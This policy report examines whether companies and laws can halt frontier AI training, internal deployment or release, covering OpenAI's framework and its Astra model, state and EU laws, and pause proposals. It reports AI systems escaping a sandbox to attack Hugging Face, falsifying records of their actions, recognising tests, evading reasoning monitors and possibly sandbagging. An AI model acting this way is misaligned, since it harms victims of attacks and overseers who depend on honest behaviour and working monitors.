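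OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A more basic limitation is that the halt depends on what a model can do, not on whether anyone can control it. The framework treats a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources as a subject for further research. If a model developed this ability, OpenAI would start tracking the ability formally. If a High or Critical model could deceive its overseers or sabotage its safeguards, OpenAI would have to show that the safeguards still worked. Neither discovery would trigger a halt by itself.

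OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to a test of control, because the company lists losing human control among the dangers at that level. A model reaches the threshold if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

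In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Axios reported that the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. But by then, OpenAI had known for 11 days that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI's August pause on Astra exempted training and testing that met the new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also introduced behavioural tests whose results could block the model's internal use, and it restricted that use for an initial period before letting more staff use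 Astra as a coding agent.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI announced the new controls and its suspicion about Astra on the same day. If those controls counted as specifying a Critical standard, the framework required almost no halt. But most people would take "halt further development" to mean stopping work on the model, which OpenAI did not do. The partial pause was still a serious measure, and it started before OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical.

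Another new rule is a small conditional halt. Automated monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

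#### The evidence for going ahead

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, judged its safeguards good enough, and announced that it would soon release the model, which it did two days later. Part of the evidence came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. With its product safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while OpenAI reported that Astra never did.

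The AI publication Transformer called the release irresponsible. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that Astra's good behaviour in Apollo's tests was not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's own researchers found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, and wrote that they "would likely be unable to catch it" if the model deliberately did badly on a test. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulation similar to the summer's incidents, where it wrote malicious code and invented fake identities to get it accepted. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently in a real one.

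These results weaken the evidence that Astra was controllable, though they do not show that it was uncontrollable. Under "stop until shown controllable", they would be a strong reason to wait. Under OpenAI's framework, the test is instead whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki made a new promise that relates more closely to control. He said the company would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a certain level", and would "withhold scaling" until it had regained enough confidence. Transformer objected that if Astra had not already reached that level, nobody knows what the level is.

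#### GPT-6.2

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new Astra was better than the old one at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. It was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the High threshold for self-improvement, one step below the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt.

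OpenAI had been using both models internally, with controls similar to those for customers. It responded to the ratings by strengthening monitoring, security and other safeguards, and went ahead with the release. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting the self-improvement rating, but did not expect the extra measures to be enough "if it mattered most". By November, OpenAI was treating a Critical rating for cybersecurity as something to manage with safeguards while it continued to build and sell models.

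### How the promises compare

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, the company would not "develop or deploy" a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The Seoul promise covers training as well as release, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can set them so high that it never expects to reach them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not fit well with the promise, because the company could now report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still proceed.

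Companies revise their policies often, so the dates below matter, and later versions may differ.

| Promise | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No development if the company cannot keep risk below its thresholds | Depends on what "deploy" means | No deployment on the same condition | Each company |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Delay only in some competitive situations | 14-day wait before use in capabilities research, under a separate pledge | Keeps existing safeguards; stronger ones depend on rivals | Anthropic; its board and trust approve some risk reports |
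| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Safeguards at Critical, and at High for large-scale use of cyber-capable models | Safeguards from High upwards | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | A hold was one option in the 2024 version | Review of the safety case before large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Review of the safety case before launch | Google's internal governance bodies |
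| Meta (February 2025) | Stop at the critical level | Only a small number of experts have access at the critical level | No release at the high level until Meta reduces the risk | Meta's senior decision-makers |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Depends on what "deployment" means | Pause on the same condition | Microsoft's executives or their delegates |
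| xAI (August 2025) | Criteria concern deployment | Depends on what "deployment" means | Must meet xAI's test criteria | xAI |

Meta and Microsoft promised more than Google DeepMind or xAI, because they said they would stop development. But Meta's 2025 framework dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so it might not have required a halt if a model escaped its operators without helping anyone carry out such an attack. xAI included a test related to control, but the standard was low. A model could pass if it lied less than half the time on the honesty benchmark MASK.

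Each company decides whether it has met its own condition. An outside evaluator may advise it, but none of these policies gives an outsider the power to stop a training run.

### Which companies have actually stopped

OpenAI has publicly stopped training over concerns about control. Its longest known stop delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI didn't say when the delay began, but if it was on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, the delay lasted about five and a half weeks. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold at the start of September.

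Anthropic has stopped for shorter periods or at different stages. It waited 24 hours before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company, and it paused one pretraining run for six weeks. The 14-day wait is the most recent of these stops.

These cases show that a frontier company can interrupt training and internal use without waiting for its rivals. But each interruption was partial and lasted days or weeks, and Axios wrote in August that neither company was stopping, so the cases are much weaker evidence that a company would stop until it had solved a hard control problem.

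Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, still thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. But he expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned. Market pressure could shorten a pause when verification requires a longer one, since the models that are hardest to verify may also be the most valuable to sell.

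Outsiders can accuse a company of breaking its promises but may struggle to settle the matter. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI disputed. The group also alleged that the release broke state law, which could expose the company to millions of dollars in penalties (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A promise made voluntarily may therefore have legal consequences if a law requires the company to keep it.

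## Which stages the law can stop

The watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety rules and follow them but does not limit the risks they may take. Most AI legislation similarly relies on disclosure. By early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union gave officials a clear power to stop a training run, and only the EU's gave them an explicit power to take a model off the market.

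### How US states settled on disclosure

California first tried to regulate training with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut everything down, including the training itself. The plan had to state when the developer would order a shutdown, so each company would have set its own conditions for one.

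SB 1047 would also have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. They could still have trained and evaluated it, but not used it internally for anything else. California's attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. That is a good objection if the danger depends on how people use a model, but not if the model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

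SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the compute threshold but dropped the ban. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. This gives the state information about a stage the public rarely sees, but the state can't order a company to stop. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue cutoff and far less for the leading developers.

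SB 53 can turn a company's promise to halt into a legal duty. If OpenAI's framework commits it to halt development at the Critical level and it continues anyway, the state could seek a fine. But companies can reduce this risk by promising less, and they can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives them a reason to make vaguer promises.

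The law's definition of an incident also explains IFP's finding that the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Companies have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the attack hurt nobody. They also have to report some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but not deception during a test designed to bring it out.

New York made a similar change within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will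 face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that auditors assess whether a company is following its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

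Anthropic supported all three laws. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so the company wanted disclosure first and stricter rules once there was more evidence. By June 2026, Amodei thought there was enough evidence for stricter rules.

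### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws, but it mainly regulates products. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It also exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that term refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it probably wouldn't cover a test that was meant to stay in a sandbox but didn't.

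The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The risks to consider include those from developing the model, so the Act has some influence on stages before release if the model will be sold in the EU.

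MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. In the EU, a developer whose training run passes 10^25 operations takes on extra duties but may continue training.

The Act's requirements are less clear for a model that never leaves the company. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, within limits, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The preamble also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A frontier model that spends months writing its developer's code and helping to design its successor could fall under any of these sentences. OpenAI's research model, which had no customers and was taking part in a test, was probably outside the Act.

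Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if it finds serious grounds for concern, require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also order the developer to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't list pausing a training run among the Commission's powers. The Commission might argue that a pause reduces risk, but a company would probably challenge such an order in court.

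The EU's voluntary code of practice covers development more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with developing a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Commission monitors this conditional commitment to halt, but each company still sets the level of risk it will accept.

### What the White House has asked for

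The US government has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

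A company's staff may start using a model well over a month before its release. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted by Transformer, called the 30 days a reasonable compromise but thought that what the government learns about internal deployment mattered more. He said Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. Dean Ball opposed the order because he thought it was preparing the way for a licensing system for models.

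The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, also covers training. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
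- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed

The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

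All of this remains voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start". The Accord refers vaguely to future laws but doesn't specify what result would require a company to stop, and an auditor who found that the controls had failed would have no power over the next training run. When the government wanted Fable 5 off the market in June, it used export controls.

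| Law or agreement | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, safety plan and shutdown ability required beforehand | Ban if the risk is unreasonable | Ban if the risk is unreasonable | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| SB 53 | Published framework and security for weights | Risk summaries sent to the state | Published report | None; fines only |
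| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | None; fines only |
| SB 315 | Audit against the company's own framework | As far as the framework covers it | As far as the framework covers it | None for the auditor |
| EU AI Act | Notice and risk assessment for models bound for the market | Unclear | Full duties | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| White House Accord | Monitoring and audits | Monitoring and audits | Monitoring and audits | None |

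### California's case against OpenAI

A state can also sue over harm that has already happened. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the summer's hacking was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the case will test whether a company can be held liable for what it does before it has a product.

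Liability law can in principle apply to AI research before a model is released. Product liability is a poor fit for a research model because it usually concerns things a company has supplied to someone. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, so a factory that floods its neighbour can be liable before it has sold anything. If courts applied negligence to AI testing, developers would have a financial reason to secure a sandbox or delay a dangerous test, even where no AI law required it.

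Much could depend on what OpenAI should have foreseen. Its staff had noticed unauthorised internet access in May, and it resumed testing after the incident on 5 July. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. But Cotra, who works on this kind of risk professionally, wrote that the attack surprised her. OpenAI could reasonably argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to work together in this way, though the state doesn't need to show that anyone predicted the details if it can show that some kind of escape was likely.

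A victory for California would probably change how companies test models more than whether they build them. Lawsuits also work badly against the largest risks. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more, and after an irreversible loss of control there might be no court to hear the case. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei argues for adding regulation while keeping liability in full, so that companies don't escape liability just by complying with an AI law.

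### Anthropic's proposals of June and November

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law that would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models, with fines that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The power would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared the plan to the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A model would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse its release if it failed.

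Blocking releases addresses some of the four dangers better than others. It can keep a model from someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but automated AI research takes place inside the company, and a loss of control might too. The framework would also require developers to secure their whole development environment and publish regular risk reports. These measures would help, but if a report described an uncontrollable internal model, the main power available under the framework would be to keep that model from customers. Amodei wrote that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

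#### The leaked draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it already was to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether and how its ideas on pacing could become law.

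Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected this defence because legislators take a draft bill as what its sponsor is asking for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

#### The November principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes much further than either document. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the fullest account of its five principles. Under these principles, the government could also block internal training and internal deployment, but only to prevent an unacceptable risk to the public, and only through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

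| | June framework | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests of frontier models and regular risk reports | Also each time a company starts training or internally deploying a new frontier model |
| What government could block | Deployment | Release, internal training and internal deployment |
| Outside checks | Testing and review by independent evaluators | Mandatory testing, plus evaluators inside the company with roughly the access of employees |
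| Speed | No limit | A limit on AI improving itself, and another on the whole industry's rate of progress |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong | Mostly free to go further than federal law |

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a legal version of Anthropic's own waiting period for significantly more capable frontier models. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, although Anthropic has adopted only 14. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for about 16% of the time before its successor arrived. A 60-day wait would do so for two thirds of that time, and with a 90-day wait the company would always be using the previous model. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to a car slowing from 90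 km/h to 50 in fog, but changed the 50 to 85 after seeing the 14-day offer.

Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on a release. An inspector would need to know which model had helped with which experiment, and a company could describe work on capabilities as safety research or debugging. The evaluators inside the company could check this, so the principle on speed depends heavily on the principle on access. Legislators would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities", which would probably be difficult, since METR and Anthropic have struggled to measure how much research is accelerating.

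The fifth principle, a legal form of pacing that would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry, is the least developed. Officials could still use the power to block training to impose a conditional halt if they treated missing evidence of control as an unacceptable risk, but Amodei doesn't propose that standard.

He has also argued against relying on his own company's good intentions. Stanton quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could put the public at risk.

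### The Obernolte and Trahan bill

The main federal bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June and introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. Transformer called the draft the best AI safety bill so far. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and have it license private auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company's measures against catastrophic risks were adequate and, if not, say what the company should do differently.

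The June draft didn't require companies to follow that advice. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the introduced version would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce those risks. If the bill became law in that form, and an auditor concluded that only stopping a training run would be enough, the company would have to stop it. A private auditor would then have more power over training than any US official has under current AI laws, though an auditor paid by the developer might hesitate to use it.

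The draft's most disputed clause would override state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate "deployment". A state could still keep a dangerous model from its residents, but it couldn't pass a law like SB 1047, and regulating the stages before release would be left to Congress. Supporters thought this was a reasonable concession to start building federal oversight quickly. Several safety groups opposed the draft, and some critics thought it might also override state laws that protect children.

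OpenAI wanted a weaker federal role. In a policy paper from the same week, the company supported mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models but opposed giving the government any power to "approve or block deployments".

The bill had not become law by early December. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, when unpassed bills expire. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation, and thought it possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would join Democrats to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen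 the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics of these proposals suspect that the leading companies are asking for rules that would protect their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the public should not entrust Amodei with so much power. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse his company of "regulatory capture", bending regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

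Compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. A speed limit might also keep the companies in their current order, which would protect the leader.

Anthropic's June framework would exempt smaller developers. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The state laws also put most of their duties on companies above a revenue threshold. These thresholds protect start-ups fairly well, though a company that grows past them takes on compliance costs just as it begins to compete with the leaders. A waiting period could even help the leader's rivals, because the company with the best model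 would have the most to lose by not using it.

The other complaint is that large companies will write rules too weak to restrain them. Hashim thought the leaked bill read as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. The bill is better evidence for this complaint than for the claim that Anthropic wants to crush its competitors. Exempting small companies doesn't address weak rules for large ones, so a legislator worried about both complaints could keep the exemption and take advice on the rest of the bill from people who don't sell AI.

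### Why legislators tend to regulate release

A release is easy to see because companies announce it, customers notice it, and officials can tell whether a model is still on sale. But a government has to know that a training run is taking place before it can regulate it. In 2023, the Biden administration ordered developers to report plans to train very large models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

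Regulating releases also fits existing law. The EU has kept unsafe machines and toys off the market for decades, and the AI Act uses the same tools, including withdrawal and recall. These tools also give the EU power over foreign companies, which have to comply if they want European customers. The Commission can't send inspectors to stop a training run in Texas, but it can keep the resulting model out of Europe.

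Stopping research raises harder constitutional questions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, and the AI Act's preamble includes a commitment to respect it. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A law that forbade people to study or publish certain algorithms would meet strong objections in both the EU and the United States. When the US government paused gain-of-function research in 2014, it avoided much of this problem by withholding grants, an option it doesn't have with AI companies.

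These objections are weaker against a limit on training. Scientific freedom doesn't entitle a chemist to store nerve gas on a residential street. Similarly, a frontier training run uses a huge industrial facility, and a government can regulate what happens there without telling anyone what to think or publish.

Other safety laws already apply before a product goes on sale if testing could hurt people. In the United States, a drug company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it tries a new drug on people. The FAA, Amodei's model for regulating AI, requires a manufacturer to get permission before flying a prototype, because the aircraft could crash into bystanders. OpenAI needed no such permission in July to set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks.

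## Proposals for a moratorium and who supports them

Because officials have no clear legal power to stop a training run, people who want a halt must persuade companies to stop voluntarily or governments to pass new laws. Campaigners have tried both since 2023, but the proposals with the most support inside AI companies would not halt any research.

### The 2023 letter and its aftermath

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and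 outside experts would write shared safety rules. Other AI research could continue.

More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time, but that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. That complaint was fair, because nobody can say for certain whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4 until someone has trained it.

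Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. They placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a halt to any AI work.

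### From a pause to a prohibition

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs FLI, published a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would let people keep building specialized tools, such as a model that may predict the shapes of proteins better than any scientist but has no other skills and does not act on its own.

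To prevent the dangerous combination of all three properties, Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations and the speed at which anyone may run a system at 10^20 operations per second. The speed limit would apply inside companies too, so unlike a halt on training, it could restrict what a developer does with a model it already has. He would also impose strict legal liability on developers who combine the three properties.

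The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once there was "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama.

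The scientific consensus condition is a version of "stop until shown controllable". The public buy-in condition is a separate requirement, because people might reject a superintelligence even if scientists had shown that it was safe. The statement does not specify how much agreement counts as consensus or how to measure buy-in. It also has no compute threshold, so a government would have to decide which of today's training runs count as developing superintelligence, and a developer could always describe its next model as something less.

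ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, also wants to prevent superintelligence, on the grounds that no method exists to control AI systems smarter than people. It counts more than 60 British parliamentarians as supporters and has presented a draft bill to the prime minister's office.

### Senator Sanders's bills

In December 2025 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a law to impose one until Congress had passed safeguards. The moratorium would eventually limit training by limiting the supply of computing power.

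On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence itself (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). Twenty days later, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that, so the bill would cover slightly smaller systems than the 2023 letter did. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development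 and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Those conditions for ending the pause are administrative, so no one would have to show that they could control the systems. A president could end the pause quickly by filling the posts and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

The ban has no end date or conditions for lifting it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models arguably do that already. If a court agreed, they would fall under the permanent ban rather than the temporary pause, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction. The other part covers systems that could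 plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Both parts describe what a system can do, so the ban would apply even to a superintelligence that people had shown they could control.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but he also pointed to a ban on systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. That ban could also cover existing models, since agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified records of their own actions.

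*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill under which a person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which Sanders compared to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Cappelletti gave the bill long odds in a Republican Congress but reported support from several employees of leading AI companies. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

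### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many more employees of AI companies have signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier". It says that AI might soon advance faster than people can understand or control, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it down deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* a day after publication, a little under half from Anthropic. He quotes estimates that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages use LinkedIn's employee counts, which include many people who do not work on AI models. Senior researchers were more likely to sign, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed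 the statement.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. But some of them may want one soon. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that people might urgently want an international slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development" in the near future. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed a stop, and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Both could sign because the text asks only for the means to slow down. The 1,224 signatures are therefore good evidence of alarm inside the companies but weak evidence of support for a halt.

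### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now, because AI's help in building its own successors had sped up progress since roughly the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

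His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training, report incidents and help assess its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

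Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI did the same. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The second step needs the government's help, partly because some agreements between rivals could be illegal. Amodei acknowledged that companies and governments could take the steps in a different order.

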